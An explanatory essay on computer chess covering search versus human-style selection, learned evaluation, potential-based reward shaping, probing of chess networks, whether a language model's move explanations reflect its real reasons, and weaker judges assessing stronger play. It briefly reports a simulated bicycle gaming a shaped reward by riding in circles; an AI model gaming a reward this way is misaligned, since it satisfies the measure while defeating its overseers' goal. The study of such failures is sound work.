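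Botvinnik's team never finished Pioneer, and the program never played a complete game in public. ChessBase reports that when Thompson visited the team in Moscow, the programmers explained how Pioneer could find Botvinnik's famous bishop sacrifice against José Raúl Capablanca from 1938, but they could not show him the program or the computer.

The harshest critic was Hans Berliner, who also built human-style programs and admired Botvinnik's 1970 book for its exact descriptions of what top players see at a glance. In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, Berliner examined the few analyses Botvinnik had published. One covered a well-known pawn ending in only 28 positions, but one of its lines illegally captured a king. Other programs of the time could have solved the ending in seconds by searching nine plies. In a position from a 1989 Kasparov game, Botvinnik's program stopped searching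 just before a queen check that would win a rook, because it rated White as safe. Berliner's program, which combined human-style methods with much more search, found a win for White.

Berliner argued that no plan can account for everything that might go wrong, so a program needs search to test its plans. He estimated that, in another of Botvinnik's examples, reaching the right verdict without search would take 20 pages of code, while a search would need to examine about 20 more positions.

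An unfinished program can show that human-style selection is hard to write down, but not how strong a program using it would be. Programs that competed are better evidence of strength. Through version 3.6, Northwestern University's program Chess used its evaluation function both to score the positions at the end of each line and to pick a few plausible moves to search earlier in the line. These versions won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972.

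Its programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, were still unhappy with the way it selected moves. In 1973 they rewrote it to search every legal move, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" in an explanation quoted in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. Chess 4.0 won that year's North American championship within months, and version 4.6 won the world championship in 1977.

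These results don't isolate the effect of selection. The rewrite changed many other things, and Chess 4.0 lost to Chaos, a selective program, at the first world championship in 1974. In 1980 Belle, which searched deeply on special hardware, tied with Chaos for first place and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search makes up for a lack of knowledge.

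Marsland's account of Cray Blitz, the 1983 world champion, separates the two jobs more clearly. Early versions used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time saved was often not worth the risk. Once the program ran on a faster computer, its programmers stopped discarding moves but kept much of the chess knowledge, even though it was slow to compute.

More search can correct a bad score, but it can't help if the program never examines the right move. If an engine discarded every line leading to the Kling and Horwitz setup as drawn, it would miss wins even if a tablebase could score the final position. Stockfish also skips most moves, but its developers test the skipping rules in games, and the engine searches some moves again when a shallow search suggests they are better than expected.

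### A target to imitate

An experiment in Go tested imitation directly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, started with random weights and learned by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of expert games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

The human-trained network started out stronger. It chose the expert's move 60.4 percent of the time on test games from the same collection, and it predicted the moves and winners of professional games better than the self-play network did. The self-play program, though worse at imitating experts, beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

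Imitating experts can limit an engine's strength because training treats any departure from the expert's move as an error, even when the other move is better. A network trained on old endgames of two bishops against a knight would learn from players who wrongly thought the defender could hold a draw.

Human games do less harm as a starting point. AlphaGo Master began by imitating them and then improved through self-play. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. It later lost 11–89 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero. That match doesn't show how much the human games held it back, because Master also used handcrafted inputs and an older method of scoring positions by playing them out.

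Learning without human examples also had drawbacks. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are sequences of captures that can run across the whole Go board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

### A fixed vocabulary

A handcrafted evaluation can limit strength even when game results set all its weights, because tuning can't make distinctions that the terms don't describe. Suppose having both bishops is worth 60 centipawns in open positions and −20 in closed ones, and the two kinds are equally common. An engine with one term for the bishop pair will do best with a weight of +20, which is wrong by 40 centipawns in both cases, however many games are used for tuning.

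A programmer who notices the problem can add a term for closed positions, but that term will miss further distinctions. For example, a position may be closed on one side of the board and about to open on the other. Texel's odd penalty for a queen on b7 probably arose because no term described a poisoned pawn.

Search can sometimes correct the score without a new term. According to the Stockfish 18 release notes, a method called correction history adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search. The developers credit it and other changes with improving how the engine scores fortresses, which are defensive setups that the stronger side can't break.

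### An input that training can override

The threat inputs in Stockfish 18 encode which pieces attack or defend others. Its earlier inputs recorded each piece's position relative to a king. A network can in principle work out from those positions that a bishop attacks a rook, but it has to check that no piece stands between them. A small network that must run millions of times a second has little capacity for such calculations.

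People chose to describe threats, but training determines how much a threat counts. It can give a threat a large weight, a small one or none, and the weight can depend on the rest of the position. Shannon, in contrast, fixed the penalty for a weak pawn at half a pawn wherever the pawn stood.

A useless input would still slow the engine. Pohl (2025) reports in *Stockfish TI is coming* that threat inputs made the engine 20 to 25 percent slower than a network of the same size without them. Stockfish usually loses about 2 Elo for each percent of speed it loses, so this slowdown alone would weaken it by very roughly 50 Elo in fast games. Early versions were weaker in those games, but by November 2025 the new network no longer was, so its better evaluation had made up for the lost speed. The gain grew with thinking time and was about 7 Elo in an unfinished test of very long games.

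For version 19, Stockfish's developers removed threat inputs that had proved redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns, which they say increased strength. Shannon's formula already included relations between pawns, since it counted doubled, isolated and backward pawns. The developers don't give a separate Elo figure for either set of inputs.

An input for the Kling and Horwitz setup would do little harm even if its designer believed the books. It would indicate only whether the setup was on the board, and the network would learn from training on correct results that the defender usually loses.

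### A reward for good positions

A program can also learn from human scores as extra rewards during training. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize its total reward. The result of a game is a poor measure of individual moves, so programmers sometimes add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping.

Shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle received a reward for driving towards a goal but no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

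Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. In chess, a state is a position, and Φ could be the material score. When the program moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. Under the theorem, these extra rewards don't change which policies, or ways of choosing moves, are optimal.

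Suppose γ is 1 and a program captures a pawn, captures two more, loses a rook and then captures another two pawns. Its material score starts at 0 and becomes +1, +3, −2 and then 0.

| Change in score | Reward under the theorem | Reward for captures only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 to +3 | +2 | +2 |
| +3 to −2 | −5 | 0 |
| −2 to 0 | +2 | +2 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+5** |

Under the theorem, every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores affect the total. The program finishes level and receives nothing extra, whereas a program rewarded for every capture receives 5 points for the same sequence.

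Rewarding captures can make a loss score higher than a win. Suppose a win is worth 10 points, a loss −10, and each pawn's worth of captured pieces 1. A program that captures 30 pawns' worth of pieces and loses gets 20 points, while one that wins quickly after capturing 5 gets only 15. With the theorem's rewards, the win is worth 20 points more than the loss, whatever the program captured.

### Conditions of the theorem

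The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A chess position as Shannon defined it is such a state if it also records repetitions. The potential can depend only on the state, not on how the program reached it.

If γ is 1, every game must also end eventually, and the potential must be zero in the final state. If the final potential weren't zero, a program that is a queen ahead could stalemate its opponent and keep the 9 points for the queen despite the draw. Setting it to zero takes those points back on the last move.

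Ng and his colleagues proved their result for a single learner, but chess has two players. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved the corresponding result for games with several players in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. The extra rewards don't change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Their proof also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the game.

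With one player, the extra rewards lower the value of every move in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best move stays the best. Klassen notes that the same subtraction applies under any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

The potential form is also necessary, unless more is known about the task. Any other kind of extra reward based on the move and the states before and after it could make the program prefer a worse policy in at least one task. Other rewards can still work in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, observes that most successful robotics projects have used simpler rewards without this guarantee.

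The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that a program with limited training will find it. Course notes from Brown University (2024) warn that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste effort on bad options. A good one helps by directing effort toward better options. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these rewards has the same effect on learning as changing the program's initial estimates of each move's value. A human heuristic used this way is therefore a first guess that results can correct.

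If the potential scored the Kling and Horwitz setup as a draw, a program would at first overrate the defender's chances but could learn from its losses. But an ordinary engine that uses the same score in its search picks the line whose final position scores best, and nothing later cancels the error.

### When computing power is scarce

A human heuristic that would limit a fully trained program can still help one with little training. Lothian, Nagy and colleagues (2022, *TDDE19*) built a small version of AlphaZero in a student project at Linköping University. They trained it for 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, and it played about 100,000 games against itself, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

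The students trained one version to predict the result of the game. It learned slowly, so they trained another to predict the current difference in material, except in finished positions. One student, rated about 800 on Chess.com, played three games against each version. The version trained on material won all three, and the one trained on results lost all three.

Six games against one weak player can't measure the difference. Both versions also lost every game against Stockfish at its weakest setting, about 1350 Elo. The games do fit the students' description of how the programs played. The version trained on results often left pieces undefended and missed free captures. The other version captured whatever it could, even when this caused long-term problems, and it was bad at finishing games.

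The students called their method reward shaping, but the theorem doesn't cover it because they replaced the result with material as the target for most positions. The theorem requires adding changes in potential to the original reward. More training would have made the program better at predicting material, which is already visible on the board, without teaching it which sacrifices win.

The project also compared evaluation functions in an ordinary search. A simple handcrafted function beat everyone who challenged it at the students' presentation. A small network of the kind Stockfish uses, trained on about four million positions, won no games against the 1350-rated version of Stockfish.

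Human knowledge had given KnightCap and the human-trained Go network a similar head start.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into a system. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the system. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power. He cited Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as an example of search outperforming human chess knowledge.

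The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that Deep Blue relied on both search and handcrafted features. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them using thousands of these features. One gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

Deep Blue was a hybrid, as Nielsen says, but its number of features doesn't show how much those features contributed. In Schaeffer and Marsland's tests of Phoenix, the routines with the most rules added the least. Chess 4.0 and Cray Blitz were also hybrids. Their programmers stopped using human knowledge to discard moves but kept using it to score positions. Sutton's account fits the change in how they discarded moves better than it fits their continued use of human knowledge in scoring.

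*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, and the "soft" reading is that methods based on human knowledge have historically lost to methods based on computation. The soft reading describes AlphaGo Zero and Stockfish's replacement of its handcrafted evaluation well. The hard reading doesn't fit Stockfish, because human-designed inputs made the engine stronger even after training on over 100 billion positions.

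The benefit of threat inputs grew when the engine had more time to search, which also fits poorly with Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress. But more computing power can also be used to run a much larger network, which might learn to recognise threats without these inputs. The inputs would then only slow it down. There is no example of this happening with threat inputs in chess yet.

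Nielsen also objected that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" without giving a time scale. He guessed that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admitted he had no evidence. He is very likely right, because nobody in 1997 had anything like the computing power that trained AlphaZero, and the learning programs of the 1990s were far weaker than Deep Blue. A chess programmer who stopped using human knowledge in 1997 would have waited about twenty years for general methods to win.

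## What could people read in each kind of evaluation?

Learned evaluation made engines stronger, but people could no longer read the reasons for a score in its calculation. Suppose an engine using Shannon's formula scores a position at +70 centipawns for White. A player can look at the calculation and see that Black's weak pawns and White's extra legal moves outweigh White's deficit in material.

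A network's calculation is far too large to read, so people often write a readable summary afterwards, such as "White's pieces are more active". The summary may be true of the position but unrelated to how the network calculated its score. To find out, someone has to intervene, for example by changing the numbers inside the network that seem to record activity and checking whether the score changes. If it does, the test shows that activity is a cause of the score.

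### The printout

Stockfish has a command, *eval*, that scores the position on the board without searching. In June 2021, when the engine still contained both evaluations, Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, published its output for a position in which White is a pawn down. The classical evaluation gave these values in pawns, with positive numbers good for White:

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
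|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Rooks | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| **Total** | **−1.03** | **−2.14** |

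A chess player can follow this table and dispute it. Black is ahead mainly because of the extra pawn, the passed pawns and the threats, and White's freer pieces make up for some of that. Someone who thinks the passed pawns are harmless can leave them out of the total, which puts White only about a quarter of a pawn behind in the middlegame column.

The classical evaluation's final score was −1.00 and the network scored the same position at +1.54, so they disagreed about which side was better. The printout divides the network's score into only two parts, 0.57 for Black under "material" and 2.12 for White under "positional", and doesn't break down the 2.12 further.

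Sobczyk's change also made the command estimate each piece's value to the network by removing the piece and scoring the position again. White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04, which may be a large part of why the network scored the position in White's favor. Because removing a piece is an intervention, it shows that the piece affects the score, but it doesn't show why. For example, Black's bishop on e8 was worth only 1.62 pawns, about half as much as Black's other bishop. White's queen pins the e8 bishop to the king, which might explain the low value. But removing that bishop would also leave Black's king in check, so the number includes the effect of exposing the king.

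### What the printout leaves out

Stockfish blends the middlegame and endgame totals, so a score based on the table alone would lie between −1.03 and −2.14. The final score in Sobczyk's example is −1.00, so some further adjustment must have moved it.

In *Stockfish eval output*, a forum user named zenpawn had found more extreme cases in an earlier version. In one ending, White had a bishop and a pawn against a bare king, and the terms added up to +3.36 and +4.64. But the bishop was on the wrong colour of square to help the pawn promote, so the game was a draw, and Stockfish's final score was 0.08. A scaling factor that the table doesn't list had removed almost all of White's advantage. The remaining 0.08 was a small bonus for having the move, though two programmers who knew the code at first disagreed about where it came from. In a queen against rook ending, every term was zero but the final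 score was +5.72, because Stockfish skipped the terms and used a special function for that ending.

Terms also affect each other. In the code reproduced by the University of Vermont, Stockfish adds up the other terms and passes the total to the "winnable" term, which makes a correction based on that total. If White gains mobility, the winnable term may change too, so the mobility row doesn't always show the full effect of mobility on the score.

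A row's name can also mislead, as Texel's penalty for a queen on b7 did, because tuning does not ensure that a number matches its label.

The most important limit is that the printout explains a position, while a player usually wants to know the reason for a move. The score that Stockfish displays during a game comes from its search, so it belongs to a later position. To explain the earlier choice of castling (+40) over capturing a pawn (−50), a person would need the printouts for the two positions after Black's reply. They might look like this, in centipawns:

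| Term | After castling | After capturing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| Mobility | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| King safety | +60 | −150 | +210 |
| **Total** | **+40** | **−50** | **+90** |

The engine castles here because king safety outweighs the pawn. The method works in principle at any depth, but at 30 plies the explanation is about two positions that may have little in common with the one on the board.

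### Was it ever human-like?

When Stockfish's developers removed the classical evaluation in 2023, which weakened the engine by about 2 Elo, some users objected to losing a teaching tool. The leading critic in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* was amchess, who develops ShashChess, a modified version of Stockfish. He argued that the evaluation's terms correspond to the elements of positional play described by Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion. He said a trainer could switch terms off to imitate a weaker player's thinking, and a strong player could compare the classical score with that of the network, which he put at about 200 Elo stronger, and look for patterns in the differences. ZamChess, in *Bad idea of the community*, reposted his claim that the comparison would show where human chess ends and the "inhuman" begins.

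His main opponent, syzygy, had never heard anyone call handcrafted evaluation human-like and thought it had always produced "typical computer play". He added that old versions were still available, that the classical evaluation was a lot of code to maintain, and that Stockfish had never let users adjust its terms. The last point is wrong, because Stockfish had such settings until 2014.

The two were mostly arguing about different things. amchess was right that the terms had names a chess player would recognise. But an engine can add up familiar terms and still play nothing like a person, because it evaluates millions of positions a second and never tires of defending. Whether the terms help people improve is a separate question. amchess said many grandmasters he knew found them useful, but neither side mentioned a test of this.

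ShashChess uses the network at full strength and kept the classical evaluation only for its handicap mode. It also offers a trace meant to help people understand a position, though one user, royb, had to ask on a forum how to display it (*Shashchess*).

### Reading a network with probes

After engines stopped using handcrafted terms to choose moves, researchers began using those terms to look for human concepts inside networks, a method called probing. A network processes a position in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To look for mobility, a researcher runs many positions through the network, records the activations at one layer and calculates each position's mobility with a handcrafted formula. The researcher then fits a probe, a simple function (often a weighted sum) that predicts mobility from the activations. If the probe also predicts mobility well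 in new positions, that layer contains information about mobility in an easily readable form.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, applied this to AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). AlphaZero was a good test because it had never trained on human games, so any human concepts in its network must have come from playing chess. The researchers looked for concepts ranging from the presence of a passed pawn to mobility and a full evaluation of the position. They probed every block of layers at many points in training and plotted what the network had learned, when, and where.

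Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the network's input, which suggests that the network was computing them. Many also became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing fastest. A second training run gave very similar results. But the match with human concepts was incomplete, and the probes made systematic errors in some kinds of position.

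McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's score for a position from a set of human concepts, in effect fitting a formula like Shannon's to the network's scores. Early in training, material was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Such a formula is a readable summary of the scores, but the network doesn't use it to calculate them.

Human concepts may be easier to find in some layers of a network than in others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that probes identified human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers of a chess-playing transformer, but less accurately in deeper layers, although the deeper layers play better. Accuracy also fell significantly in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so some of the apparent understanding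 probably depended on familiar openings. The decline in deeper layers may mean that the network had replaced human concepts with others, or that it still held them in a form the probes couldn't read.

### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe can succeed by detecting a different feature that is correlated with its target. The side with more pieces usually has more legal moves, so a probe for mobility might be detecting material instead. Testing it on positions with equal material would help rule this out.

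Even when the information is there, the network might not use it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's own network and compared its scores with those of the classical evaluation to identify the main differences. In a later paper, they examined how reliable probing is, since other researchers had begun to question it. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), reports that how well a probe finds a concept is only moderately correlated with how important the concept is to the network. A list of the concepts that probes can find is therefore a poor guide to which concepts the network relies on.

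### Look-ahead inside Lc0

Interventions can provide the missing evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of Lc0's network that assigns a probability to each move. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They asked whether it finds good moves only from patterns on the board or also by looking ahead to later moves internally.

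The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Lc0's network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one puzzle, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move.

Lc0's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They altered the board slightly, such as by removing a piece, in a way that changed Lc0's answer but barely affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Lc0's network on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the correct move less likely, the original activations had mattered to Lc0's choice of that move.

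Replacing the layer 10 activations on the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the square of the first move and the square changed on the board, replacing the activations on the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 percent to 37 percent.

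The researchers also found one way this information reaches the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares in a transformer, and one head often passed it from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

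Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's next move from the activations, and it was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't simply computing the move itself.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that information about a later move is one of the causes of the network's choice in these puzzles. The explanation is still far from complete. Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly how the network finds the later move. They studied only hard tactical puzzles and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later examined the same network and found more attention heads involved in looking ahead.

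### A mechanism that the network overrides

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Lc0's network often doesn't play the right move even when its look-ahead finds it. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the correct move, but the final output was a different one. They call these forgotten puzzles, and nearly half of those they studied closely end in checkmate.

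The network was looking ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The experiments of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on them, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97 percent of cases, the network also estimated a better game result after the correct move than after the move it chose. People could therefore read two signals that favored the correct move, although the network played a different one.

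Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used terms from the handcrafted evaluation of Stockfish 8. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a term, weighted by the probability of each move. Suppose a quiet move improves the king's safety by 20 centipawns and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. If an early layer gives the quiet move a probability of 30 percent and the sacrifice 70 percent, the average is

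0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−30) = −15

If the final layer reverses those probabilities, the average is +5. The researchers found a shift of this kind. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then adjusted the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles in a set they hadn't used to choose the adjustment. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adjustments in random directions helped far less.

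A preference for safety is probably a large part of why the network overrides the right move. Safety here is defined by Stockfish's old evaluation terms, but Sandmann and colleagues note that the network may represent it differently. The losses also show that the preference is often useful. Puzzles contain far more winning sacrifices than ordinary games do, so playing safe does more harm in puzzles than it would over a whole game.

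### A language model that explains its moves

All these methods require a researcher to know which concept to look for. A player would rather have an explanation in words. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen of Princeton introduced QUEEN, a language model that reads Lc0's activations, recommends a move and explains it. They connected an Lc0 network to a small general-purpose language model and trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a certain square after a given series of moves.

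They then taught it to write explanations by giving it about 8,400 examples from GPT-5.6-Sol, one of OpenAI's models. This first version had a rating of 1782. To improve it, they had the model suggest three moves in a position and explain the three positions that followed. Another language model combined the three explanations into one for the original position. If Stockfish scored the new main line higher than the old one, the combined explanation became training data for the next version.

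Over seven rounds, the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in Lichess blitz. Each rating comes from only 32 games and could easily be off by 100 points, so the drop in the fifth round may be chance, but the overall rise of 915 points is much too large to be explained that way.

Bhaskar and colleagues also report a rating of 514 for a version that had no Lc0 network and had to work from a written list of the pieces. This is probably the rating the test gives any model that never scores, rather than a measure of this version's strength, because a version that skipped the training questions and a different model that lost all 32 of its games also received exactly 514. The fair comparison is with the first version's 1782 rather than the final 2697, because the researchers removed the network before the seven rounds. A test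 on 1,000 puzzles is more informative. The first version avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9 percent of them, and the version without Lc0 in 9.7 percent. The Lc0 network clearly matters, but how much it matters in Elo is unknown.

### Are QUEEN's reasons the real ones?

Most of the paper's tests measure whether the chess is good. QUEEN's main line contained no mistakes in 68.8 percent of tactical puzzles and 66.6 percent of ordinary positions, slightly higher rates than those of GPT-5.6-Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to grade the prose. On a scale from 1 to 5, QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations scored 3.61 for concepts, and its grading may be biased towards its own style, but QUEEN's errors are easy to find. One sample in the paper sensibly recommends moving the queen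 to c2 but also describes Black's knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

The researchers tested whether QUEEN was simply copying Lc0's preferred move and making up an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Lc0 53.8 percent of the time. That is good evidence against simple copying. But where the moves differed, QUEEN's explanation can't be an account of why Lc0 preferred its move, because it explains a different one. QUEEN could also still choose its own move first and find reasons afterwards.

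Two details of the method make this likely. A language model writes from left to right, and in the printed sample QUEEN gives the queen move before it discusses the alternatives, so that discussion can't have influenced the choice. Similarly, when a model combined the three explanations into a training example, it had to recommend the move with the best numerical score, even if the prose made another move sound better. The combined explanation then had to fit that move.

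The separation is even clearer in a variant that learned its first explanations from Stockfish's handcrafted terms instead of from GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers chose moves with a search that used Stockfish's neural network. They then calculated how each move changed the handcrafted terms, which had no part in choosing it, and put up to three of the largest changes into words, for example that a knight move gives the knight more scope. The variant nevertheless started at 2115, and after three rounds it had reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version. Explanations written after a move is chosen can therefore be useful for training a strong player, even though they don't report how the move was chosen.

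A direct test would change the reasons and check whether the move changes. Researchers could edit QUEEN's discussion of the position before it names a move, such as by inserting a false claim that the queen has no safe square, and then let it continue. They could also alter the activations that QUEEN receives from Lc0 about a single piece, and check whether the move and the stated reason change together. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report either experiment, so it is still unknown how QUEEN's readable explanations are connected to its choice of move.

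## Can a weaker player judge a stronger player's moves?

A reader of an explanation like QUEEN's must still decide whether the recommended move is good. If people score each step in training, the system earns reward only for moves they recognise as good, and it loses reward for good moves they mistake for errors. This matters little while the judges are stronger than the system. The best engines have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, so chess provides some evidence of what happens once the system is stronger than its judges.

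### A queen for two lesser pieces

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position where a grandmaster and AlphaZero chose different ninth moves for White. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

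White's bishop therefore ends up on e3 either way, with Black to move. The only difference is that in AlphaZero's line Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. By ordinary principles, White has gained nothing and given Black a free pawn move. Shannon's formula would score the two positions almost the same, because the material is identical and the number of legal moves Black has differs by at most one or two.

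A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen. The last column counts material from just before White's twelfth move, using the beginner's values.

| Move | What happens | Change for White |
|---|---|---|
| White's 12th | The queen takes a pawn on d4 | +1 |
| Black's 12th | A knight moves to g4, which lets a bishop attack the queen | +1 |
| White's 13th | A pawn takes the knight | +4 |
| Black's 13th | The bishop takes the queen | −5 |
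| White's 14th | A bishop takes that bishop | −2 |

White sacrifices the queen without getting an immediate checkmate or other quick gain, then continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

Looking at the line of play would not settle the question in this case, because a judge who counts material will reject the position after move 14 as firmly as the sacrifice itself. The judge would also have to check many more lines to confirm that Black had nothing better along the way.

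A judge who had learned the underlying concept could approve the bishop move without seeing the whole line, but only if the concept included the conditions under which it holds. "A queen is sometimes worth giving up for lasting pressure" is too general, because it also applies to the version with the pawn on h7, where White loses.

Judging a move by game results requires the least understanding. Suppose strong engines played 100 games from each position, and White scored 60 points with the pawn on h6 and 20 with it on h7. The judge could then approve the move to g5 without knowing why it works. The players would have to be strong, because weak ones probably couldn't exploit the exposed king. In weak players' games, the side with the queen would score better, which would reinforce the judge's mistake.

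### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched a network for concepts that people might not have and tried to teach them to human experts. Probing, by contrast, starts with a human concept and looks for it in the network.

AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and rejected lines. The researchers recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line, then looked for sets of weights, mostly zeros, that gave the preferred line a higher weighted sum of activations at every step. Each set they found was a candidate concept. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) on the rejected one. Weights of (0, 1, 0) would give sums of 5 and 1, so the second activation alone would separate the lines. The layers they searched had 16,384 activations each.

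To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Could another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
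- **Was it new?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from grandmaster games could. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

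| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. For these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

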